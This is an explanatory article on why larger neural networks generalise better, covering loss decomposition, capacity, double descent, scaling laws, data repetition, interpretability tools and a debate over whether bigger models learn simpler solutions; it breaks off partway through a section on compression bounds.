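# How model size affects generalisation, and what interpretability can add to explaining it

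## What capacity, generalisation and interpretability mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on example inputs, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Model size is the number of parameters, which ranges from a few thousand in toy research networks to many billions in the language models behind commercial chatbots.

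Larger networks usually do better on data they were not trained on, and over wide ranges the improvement follows regular curves called scaling laws. Nobody has a complete explanation for this. Some researchers think larger networks settle on simpler solutions, others think they can learn and retain more, and both ideas may be partly right. Researchers also disagree about whether measuring inputs and outputs is enough to explain the effect, or whether they must work out what the networks compute internally, as interpretability research tries to do.

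### Loss on old data and on new data

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to predict which mangoes are good from two numbers, colour (from green to brown) and softness. The mangoes the shopper has already eaten are the training data. A model is any rule that predicts whether a mango is good for every combination of colour and softness. Generalisation is how well the rule predicts the quality of mangoes that nobody has eaten yet.

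Loss is a number for how wrong a model's outputs are. For the mangoes it could simply be the share of misjudged fruit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Training loss is the average over the training examples, test loss the average over examples that the developers held back. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split test loss like this:

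$$\text{test loss} = \underbrace{E}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{(\text{training loss} - E)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{test loss} - \text{training loss})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

The irreducible error is the loss that would remain even for someone who knew exactly how the data was produced. For example, the next word of a novel can't be predicted with certainty, because it is partly the novelist's free choice. The approximation gap is the difference between the training loss and the irreducible error. It shrinks when the model can represent more functions, or when training finds better parameters. The generalisation gap is how much higher the loss is on new data than on the training set. It arises because the model has learned chance patterns in the training set.

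The split is an identity that holds for any model, but "generalises better" can mean either a lower test loss or a smaller generalisation gap. A model that guesses at random has no gap, even though its test loss is high. An image classifier trained for many passes over a small data set can reach zero training error, in which case all of its test error is generalisation gap. Large language models mostly see each text once or a few times, and Finzi and colleagues note that the gap then tends to be extremely small compared with the other two terms. So when a bigger language model trained this way reaches a lower test loss, nearly all of the improvement has to come from a smaller approximation gap.

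All of this assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data, as next week's mangoes from the same stall would. Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of the subject, formalises this assumption by treating training and test examples as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Mangoes of another variety, from another country, are out of distribution, and a good score on the stall's mangoes does not guarantee a good score on them.

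### Parameters, capacity and the complexity of the solution

"Capacity" can mean the number of parameters, the range of data a model can fit, or how complicated the trained model turns out to be. A polynomial shows the difference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) fits curves of the form $f(x) = w_0 + w_1x + \dots + w_{15}x^{15}$, which have sixteen adjustable coefficients and can pass through any sixteen points with different values of $x$. The paper adds a penalty to the loss that is heavier for higher powers of $x$, for instance $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, so that the fit uses high powers only where the data require them. When the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line. The model has sixteen parameters and can fit any sixteen points, but this solution can be described with two numbers.

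These terms are clearest when "model size" means the parameter count, "capacity" means the variety of input-output rules that a model and its training procedure can fit, and "complexity of the solution" means how complicated the learned rule is.

In neural networks, capacity tends to grow with size, but no general law relates the two. For example, the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has a single parameter, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which the sign of the curve can match any pattern of pluses and minuses, given the right $\alpha$. Its VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way, is therefore infinite, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recall.

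A real network's capacity can be measured by experiment. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) defined capacity as the largest sample that a network fits perfectly. They trained a network on a small sample, checked that it got every example right, then retrained it from scratch on larger and larger samples until it failed. The measured capacity was often far below the parameter count, and it depended on the data, the architecture and the optimiser. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but far fewer images with random labels.

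Another approach measures capacity in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model must have stored anything it can predict about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and raising the parameters' numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits increased it only slightly, from an average of 3.51 to 3.83. This figure is not universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar measurement with random labels and a different set-up.

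The complexity of a solution is harder to define. A common measure is description length, the length of the shortest file or program that could reproduce the trained model's behaviour. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this length depends on the description language, so a description that is short in one language can be long in another. They also point out that a low-capacity family need not contain simple rules, since one can construct a small family in which every rule is complicated.

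### Why parameter counting fails

Traditional statistics gives a reason to expect large models to generalise poorly. If we drew many training sets from the same source and fitted the same type of model to each, bias would be the distance between the average fit and the truth, and variance would measure how far the individual fits scatter around their average. For squared error, expected test error equals squared bias plus variance plus irreducible noise. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias and very little variance. A fifteenth-order polynomial drawn through sixteen noisy points without a penalty has little bias but high variance, because it swings wildly between the points in a different way for each sample. So as models grow, test error should fall at first and then rise again through overfitting, as variance increases faster than squared bias falls.

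(Bias and variance are not the approximation and generalisation gaps under other names. They compare fits across many imagined training sets, while the two gaps concern the scores of one trained model.)

A theorem from learning theory shows that we can guarantee a small generalisation gap for every possible data source only if the model family has finite capacity, and that the guarantee gets stronger as capacity gets smaller. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress how little this implies about large models. The theorem gives a condition for guaranteed success, but the idea that a high-capacity model must fail doesn't follow from it and was always an intuition.

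Zhang, Bengio and colleagues challenged the intuition with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled as an aeroplane. They then trained ordinary networks on the scrambled data, with the same architecture, optimiser and settings as for the original labels. Nothing connects the pictures to the new labels, so a network can only get them right by memorising them.

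| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The networks memorised the random labels. Training took only somewhat longer than on the real labels, and accuracy on new pictures fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise instead of pictures.

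Inception has 1.6 million parameters whether it is trained on real or random labels, but its test accuracy is 86% with real labels and 10% with random ones. No quantity that depends only on the architecture can explain this difference, because it is the same in both cases. Parameter count doesn't explain the differences between networks well either. All three networks are similar in size and fit the real training labels perfectly, but the largest has a test accuracy 33 percentage points below Inception's.

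*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the study, uses the term *effective capacity* for the part of what an architecture could express that training can reach. Random labels left practically no training error, so the classical account cannot be defended by assuming that this part is small and well-behaved. It cannot be defended by appealing to explicit regularisation either, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting such as a penalty on large parameters, because the main measures of this kind were switched off in the runs reported in the table.

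Wilson accepts the experiment's result but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. A Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. According to Wilson, such cases have been covered for decades by mathematical bounds based on how strongly a method favours the solution it found, rather than how many solutions it could have found. This seems a fair correction to the claim that theory had nothing to offer, but it does not justify a return to parameter counting. Later work further undermined the classical curve by finding double descent, in which test error falls a second time as models grow past the point of perfect fit.

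### Inductive bias

If a network could have memorised its training photographs but does well on new ones, it has learned one of many solutions that fit the training data. The data can't have determined which one, because all of these solutions fit it. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

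If every brown mango on the Groningen stall is soft and good, and every green one is hard and bad, then the rules "good if brown" and "good if soft" agree on every mango the shopper has eaten. They will also agree on next week's mangoes from the same stall, so testing a model on that stall's mangoes can't show which rule it follows. With a variety that stays green when ripe, "good if soft" still works, but "good if brown" classifies good fruit as bad.

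An inductive bias can be a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight dividing lines, or a softer preference, such as Wilson's penalty on high powers, which still allows complicated solutions if the data require them. Much of the debate about model size is about whether adding parameters changes this preference, and in which direction.

### What the tools of interpretability can establish

Test scores from the stall cannot distinguish between the two mango rules, but examining the model might. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with identical outputs can rely on quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Interpretability researchers try to find out which kind of computation a model uses by studying its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

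A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. The network often represents it as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across many neurons (the network's individual units). The strength of the pattern indicates how strongly the property is present. Single neurons make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and changing it changes behaviour related to that concept.

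The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information from which the property can be worked out, but the network may not use that information, as Belinkov (2021) emphasises in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe can also succeed when the network represents only something correlated with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which the activations did not contain the concept being probed. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, but rose when the two were correlated in the data. Similarly, if brown mangoes in the data tended to be soft, a probe for brownness would succeed on a mango network that represented only softness.

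A probe also requires a guess about what to look for. Sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, with strengths $z$. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $D(z)$ is the reconstruction. The first term punishes a poor copy, and the second punishes the use of many entries at once. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and infer what it stands for. This produces candidates for features, often surprisingly readable ones, but no proof that the network computes with them or that another dictionary would not have done as well. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when only the random starting point of the autoencoder changes. Entries can also have holes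 in them: one for "starts with S" may stay silent on the word "short" because a more specific entry has taken over.

Showing that an activation matters requires a causal intervention, which changes the activation while the network runs and records the effect on the output. Deleting a feature (ablation) tests whether the behaviour needs it, and copying in activations from a run on a different input (patching) can test whether they are enough to produce the behaviour. With the mango network, one would increase the activation along the "soft" direction, without changing the fruit's actual colour or softness, and see whether the verdict changes. This evidence is much stronger than a probe's, but it can still be misread. Many behaviours have redundant pathways, so a deletion that has no effect does not prove that the deleted part was unused. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists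 as a limitation that an artificial activation may be unlike any that real inputs produce.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as moving from whether a property is encoded, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm connects input and output. Such an algorithm is usually described as a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, a small language model predicts C using two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). The first head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C stores the information that B preceded it. At the second B, the other head attends to that position and raises the probability of C. Ablation experiments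 in small models confirmed that the behaviour depends on these heads.

Barez and colleagues write that, in practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The parts of the network left out of the circuit may handle unusual inputs, so a circuit that accounts well for the cases researchers tested can still miss what the network does with other kinds of data.

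## How test error changes as models grow

Any explanation of why larger networks generalise better has to fit two sets of measurements. When networks train for many passes over a small data set, test error can fall, rise to a peak and fall again as the networks grow, a pattern called double descent. When language models train on a very large amount of text, most of it only once, test loss falls smoothly with model size, along a curve regular enough to extrapolate.

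### Double descent

The name "double descent" comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, although physicists had described similar behaviour in the 1990s. One of their experiments used 10,000 handwritten digits and a simplified network with a fixed, random first layer, so training only set the weights on the random features from that layer. As features were added, test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve, falling and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 features, one for each training image, where the classifier was useless on new digits. This is the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit its training data exactly. With more features, the error fell again to below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

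Ordinary networks with one hidden layer gave a similar curve on 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), which is the number of images times the number of classes, because the network has to match ten outputs for every image. This rule doesn't always hold, and the convolutional networks of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues are an exception. Belkin and colleagues suggested several reasons why so few people had noticed the peak, including that it occupies a narrow range of sizes and that practitioners usually stop training once test error stops improving, which hides it.

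Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in modern architectures. They varied the width of two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet18s and plainer five-layer ones, on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class relative CIFAR-100. They also varied the width of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on two translation data sets. In place of the parameter count they used effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

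$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))] \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

$T$ is the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. $S$ is a sample of $n$ examples from the source $D$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, which they set to 0.1 without a principled reason. They hypothesise that if EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, any change that raises it will lower test error, and that raising it can increase test error only when the two numbers are about equal. The hypothesis doesn't specify how far apart the two numbers must be.

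The peaks were clearest when some training labels were wrong. In one experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues mislabelled 15% of the CIFAR-10 images at random and trained ResNet18s for 4,000 epochs (passes over the data). Test error peaked at the width where the networks could only just fit all the training data. With correct labels, test error on CIFAR-10 only plateaued around the threshold, but ResNets on CIFAR-100 and the translation models showed a peak without added noise. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that steadily falling error was the most common result, and that double descent appeared after adding label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues think wrong labels stand in for any mismatch between the data and what the model family can express.

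EMC also explains why the peak moves. Wrong labels, additional images, and shifted or mirrored copies of images make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. Longer training raises EMC, so a single large network can cross the threshold during training. Its test error falls, rises as training error approaches zero, and then falls again. A medium-sized network that only just reaches zero training error does best with early stopping.

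More training data can increase test loss. Some transformers did worse after training on 18,000 translation examples than on 4,000, because the larger sample had moved the interpolation threshold to their size.

### The peak in linear regression

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the curve exactly for linear regression. Suppose each of $n$ examples has $p$ independent random features with variance 1, and the target is a weighted sum of all $p$ features plus noise with variance 1. The squares of the true weights add up to 1.

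If $p < n$, least squares gives a single best fit. If $p > n$, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent also ends there if it starts from zero. Writing $g$ for $p/n$, the expected squared error on new examples, on top of the unavoidable noise, approaches the following as $p$ and $n$ grow:

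$$\text{excess error} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{g}{1-g} & g < 1 \\[2ex] \left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{1}{g-1} & g > 1 \end{cases}$$

The bracketed term is squared bias, and the other two terms are variance. With 200 examples, the formula gives these values:

| Features $p$ | $g = p/n$ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
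| 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.59 |
| 220 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

(Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. With the best penalty for each $g$, the standard formula for its error simplifies here to $(\sqrt{1+4g^2}-1)/2g$.)

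At $p = n$ there are 200 equations with 200 unknowns, so only one set of weights fits exactly, and it has to reproduce the noise in every example. Some combinations of features barely vary within the sample, so fitting even a little noise with them takes huge weights. These combinations vary more in new examples, where the huge weights produce large errors. Past the threshold, many sets of weights fit exactly, and each additional feature lets the solution use more and smaller weights. The squared weights add up to about 10.9 with 220 features and 0.21 with 2,000. Belkin and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in their random-feature models and interpreted it as a preference for smoother functions, which is one starting point for the view that larger models learn simpler solutions.

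In this example, the error in the second descent stays above the lowest error in the first. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1, and every row with more features than examples has a higher error than that. By 2,000 features, the weights have shrunk so much that the model is close to predicting zero. The 20-feature model has the lowest error because each row is a separate problem in which the model already has every relevant feature. Small models therefore have no bias for extra features to reduce.

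Small models rarely do this well on real data sets. Hastie and colleagues also analysed targets that depend on features missing from the model. Adding features then reduces bias, and the error can be lowest past the threshold. In another variant, the features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, so each new feature adds a little information about those variables. Past the threshold, the error falls continually as $p$ grows, and the largest models have the lowest error. They consider this variant the closest match to what researchers observe in neural networks.

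Nakkiran and colleagues similarly suspect that deep networks have effectively only one solution at the threshold, and that noise distorts it badly. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the peak has been explained rigorously in linear, random-feature and kernel models, but there is still no complete explanation for deep networks.

### Is the peak an artefact?

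The ridge column of the table has no peak. Hastie and colleagues proved that in this setting a well-chosen penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of features to examples. When the features are noisy readings of hidden variables, however, the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large models. Early stopping has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues report that many of their peaks vanish if training stops at the best moment, although a peak remained in ResNets trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images.

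*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such habits may explain why double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. The paper counts this absence against the practical relevance of double descent, but credits research on it with inspiring useful methods.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the horizontal axis of the published curves combines two different ways of making a model larger. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent in decision trees. They first added leaves to one tree until it fitted the data and could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-sized trees. When Curth and colleagues plotted the two changes separately, adding leaves gave an ordinary U- or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees only reduced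 the error. The peak occurred where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier or later moved or removed it.

Curth and colleagues argue that linear regression also switches between two ways of adding parameters, though the switch is less obvious. Past $p = n$, the minimum-norm solution still fits only $n$ independent quantities. The extra features help build a better set of $n$ combinations to fit, and this step doesn't use the targets. Curth and colleagues propose an effective number of parameters, based on how a fitted model combines the training targets when it predicts on new inputs. This number stops rising at the threshold, and plotting error against it gives a U-shaped curve again. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended the measurement to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that bigger networks do not necessarily learn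 more complex functions for unseen inputs.

This is a convincing defence of the classical U, provided that its horizontal axis measures the complexity of the solution. But someone choosing the width of a network can still see the peak. In regression and in neural networks, the experimenter makes no visible switch, and adding parameters can make the model worse and then better. Like Curth and colleagues, Wilson points out that linear models show double descent too, so it can't be peculiar to deep learning.

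### Scaling laws

Language models give a much smoother curve. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, fitted test loss with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is an estimate of the irreducible error, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, describes its basis as more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters.

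Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a collection of web text, setting the exponents equal, and obtained $E \approx 1.87$, $A \approx 521$, $B \approx 1488$ and $a = b \approx 0.353$. With equal exponents, the loss for a given budget is lowest when the last two terms are equal, which happens at

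$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/0.353} \approx 20.$$

This is the well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.56. With 70 times as many parameters and tokens, which takes 4,900 times the computation, it predicts 2.02. The reducible loss, the part above $E$, falls from 0.70 to 0.16. Each further reduction of the same size takes far more computation than the last.

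A model with 280 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens takes as much computation to train as the one with 70 billion parameters, but its predicted loss is 2.04. Although the difference in loss is small, a balanced run could reach 2.04 with only about half the computation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), early large models such as GPT-3 had a similar imbalance, with one or two tokens per parameter. Many later models are deliberately smaller and trained on more text than the rule recommends, because the rule minimises only training computation, and a smaller model takes less computation to run.

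The best ratio of tokens to parameters isn't always 20. For the same budget, two of the original paper's methods, applied to different text collections, recommended 40 billion and 73 billion parameters, and the smaller of these implies about 60 tokens per parameter. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which don't produce text strictly from left to right, need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule prescribes. The formula also becomes less reliable when extrapolated to larger budgets. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training budgets and tested it on budgets up to 50 times larger, and its predictions got worse as the gap widened.

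### Why language models are far from the threshold

The Chinchilla formula has no peak, because neither of its shrinking terms can rise as $N$ or $D$ grows. This doesn't contradict double descent, whose peak occurs near the interpolation threshold. To reach that threshold, a language model would have to predict its training text perfectly, including the part that nobody could predict.

A rough calculation puts compute-optimal models far from this threshold. The irreducible loss of 1.87 nats per token is about 2.7 bits. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would have to store about 54 bits of unpredictable text in each parameter, 15 times the limit of 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured. This ratio doesn't depend on model size, so compute-optimal models of every size are equally far from the threshold, and models trained on more tokens per parameter are further away.

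The generalisation gap also stays tiny when a model sees each text only once, because every batch is new. The number of training examples is then much larger than the model's effective model complexity (EMC), the number its training procedure can fit. In this regime, the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues also predicts that larger models have lower test error.

### Repeated data

High-quality text is running short, so developers increasingly repeat it, and repetition lets models reach the threshold again. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens, some of which were copies of a small subset. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training for certain numbers of copies. The damage could be severe even when only 10% were repeats. Repeating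 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform nearly as badly as one with 340 million. As in double descent, the damage was greatest where the loss on the repeated data approached zero.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with compute-optimal budgets, again giving 10% of the tokens to repeats. Loss was again highest at an intermediate number of copies. This was about 1,400 copies of 50,000 tokens for a model with 34 million parameters, and about 155 copies of 4.5 million tokens for one with 344 million. Loss rose by only a few per cent, but the larger model was no better than one trained without repeats using two thirds of the computation.

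The same peak in test error appears in a linear regression that lacks some of the relevant features. Every copy of a repeated example has the same chance relationship between the features the model has and those it lacks, so the regression fits that relationship as if it were a real pattern. Examples repeated only a few times carry too little weight to matter, and the model can memorise a tiny pool of repeated examples without disturbing much else. Test error peaks between these extremes, where the pool has enough weight to affect the fit and is too large to memorise harmlessly.

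Hernandez and colleagues suspected that memorising the repeated text uses up a large fraction of the model's capacity, but newer figures make this doubtful. At 2.7 bits per token, memorising 4.5 million tokens would take about 12 million bits, or 1% of the capacity of a 344-million-parameter model by Morris and colleagues' estimate. That estimate comes from a different set-up, but the discrepancy is large.

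Repeating the whole corpus is less harmful at first. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second epoch is worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. In their main experiments, the extra loss compared with fresh data followed a single variable:

$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs, $U$ the number of unique tokens, and the loss is in bits per byte of text. Take a model with 300 million parameters and a budget of 6 billion tokens. Four epochs over 1.5 billion unique tokens give $z = 0.6$ and cost about 0.01 bits per byte. Sixteen epochs over 375 million give $z = 12$ and cost about 0.29.

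Larger models tolerate less repetition of their training data when they have fewer unique tokens per parameter, not simply because they are larger. With a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. On web text, the best number hardly changed when the corpus grew in proportion to the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a compatible result, with theory for linear regression and experiments on language models.

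By the storage arithmetic above, a model could memorise a corpus of up to about 1.3 tokens per parameter. In the fixed-corpus experiment, only the models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters did worse after 32 epochs than after one. They had 1 and 0.5 training tokens per parameter, both below that limit. This may be a coincidence, and loss had begun to rise in smaller models too, but it is what one would expect if the interpolation threshold were responsible.

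Performance depends on fine-tuning as well as pretraining loss. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model for many epochs on a small set of worked reasoning examples can work better than fine-tuning it for one epoch on a larger set, with the same number of training steps.

Regularisation helps here as it does in linear regression. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a repetition penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to $(R-1)N/U$. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero much as a ridge penalty does. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times its standard strength, the fitted repetition penalty shrank by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits on repetition are probably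 too strict for a well-regularised model.

Lovelace and colleagues also tested how to use a large compute budget with only 500 million unique tokens. The ordinary Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model reached a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.7 against 20.4, even though it had more than four parameters for every unique token.

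## The view that larger models settle on simpler solutions

Past the interpolation threshold, every model fits its training data perfectly, so the fit can't explain why larger models do better on new data. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher posting as evhub (2019), argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that the improvement must come from inductive bias. Many solutions fit the data equally well, and larger models arrive at better ones. Hubinger assumes that the inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, is roughly a preference for simple solutions. If so, larger models generalise better because their solutions are simpler, even though the models have more parameters.

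### Hubinger's argument and the replies

The argument also has a Bayesian form. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is its plausibility before any data arrive, and a likelihood, which measures how well it fits the data. Suppose training selects the hypothesis with the best combination of the two from a set that keeps growing. At first, the larger set supplies hypotheses with higher likelihood, until some fit the data perfectly, including the noise. Likelihood can't rise any further after that, so a larger set can only help by supplying hypotheses with a higher prior.

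Hubinger proposed that larger models settle on simpler solutions as an argument against the idea that inductive biases will stop mattering as models and data sets grow. The underlying safety concern was about learned optimisers, which are models that internally search for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger regards these as simple, compressed policies, so a stronger preference for simplicity could make them more likely.

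Several replies disputed the premise. A commenter called samsamoa pointed out that early stopping, which is standard practice, removes double descent. Hubinger accepted this, but replied that double descent still helps to explain why bigger models are better: they can fit larger data sets and have better inductive biases. Samsamoa objected only to the idea of a sharp change from the first advantage to the second, and thought that both improve performance smoothly across all sizes. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, started from the premise that larger models are more complex and concluded that something strange must be happening in double descent. Shah doubted that it occurs in most realistic settings, and expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data perfectly. Language models have so far matched that expectation. By the storage estimate given earlier,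 compute-optimal models of every size are far from the threshold, so the strict form of Hubinger's argument doesn't apply to them.

The inference from better generalisation to simplicity is also weak. Hubinger justifies it with Occam's razor: if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalises better, that one must be simpler. Unless someone measures simplicity separately, this is true by definition. In the linear regression discussed earlier, we can measure it by the size of the weights. Past the threshold, the weights and the error shrank together, as Hubinger would predict. But the largest model did no better than always predicting zero, which is simpler still, and it did far worse than the model with 20 features. Small weights protect a model from fitting noise, but they don't by themselves help it learn the true relationship.

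John Maxwell, another commenter, objected that people use "simple" for two different properties. A function can be smooth, meaning that its output changes little when its input changes a little, or it can have a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. A ridge penalty makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the parameters shortens the description without making the model smoother. Evidence that SGD favours smooth functions is therefore not evidence that it favours functions with short descriptions.

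Hubinger leaned towards description length but doubted that larger models literally have shorter descriptions, because their parameters contain a lot of noise. The claim was about an "essential complexity" that excludes the noise, but nobody in the discussion could define this term. Hubinger also limited the claim to models trained on the same data. When Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's concept of a dog should be simpler than an image classifier's, Hubinger replied that the person had probably learned from far more data and could well have the more complicated concept.

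### Flexible models with a soft preference

Wilson defends a version of the view that doesn't depend on double descent. Wilson recommends making a model flexible enough to fit almost anything and giving it a soft inductive bias towards simple solutions, rather than restricting it to prevent overfitting.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers. Wilson compared it with a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one, on three target functions of different complexity and with different amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both in every case. It did about as well as the second-order polynomial when data were scarce, and as well as the unpenalised fifteenth-order one when data were plentiful.

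Image-recognition models can similarly learn from data a rule that is built into other models. The design of a convolutional network builds in the rule that shifting an image should shift the network's internal representation in the same way. Vision transformers don't have this rule built in, but Wilson cites experiments in which trained transformers followed it even more closely than convolutional networks did.

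The loss used to train an ordinary neural network doesn't penalise complicated functions. According to Wilson, adding parameters implicitly creates a similar preference for simplicity, so size helps both by making models more flexible and by strengthening their bias towards compressible solutions. As evidence for the stronger bias, Wilson cites one study in which the data constrained the parameters of larger trained networks along fewer directions, and another in which larger language models generated sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence). Wilson calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question.

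### Why a compressible model must generalise

According to standard theory, a huge model can generalise if its solution has a short description. Suppose a single rule is chosen before anyone looks at the data, and its loss on each example lies in a range of width $\Delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its expected loss exceeds its average loss on $m$ independent examples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}$.

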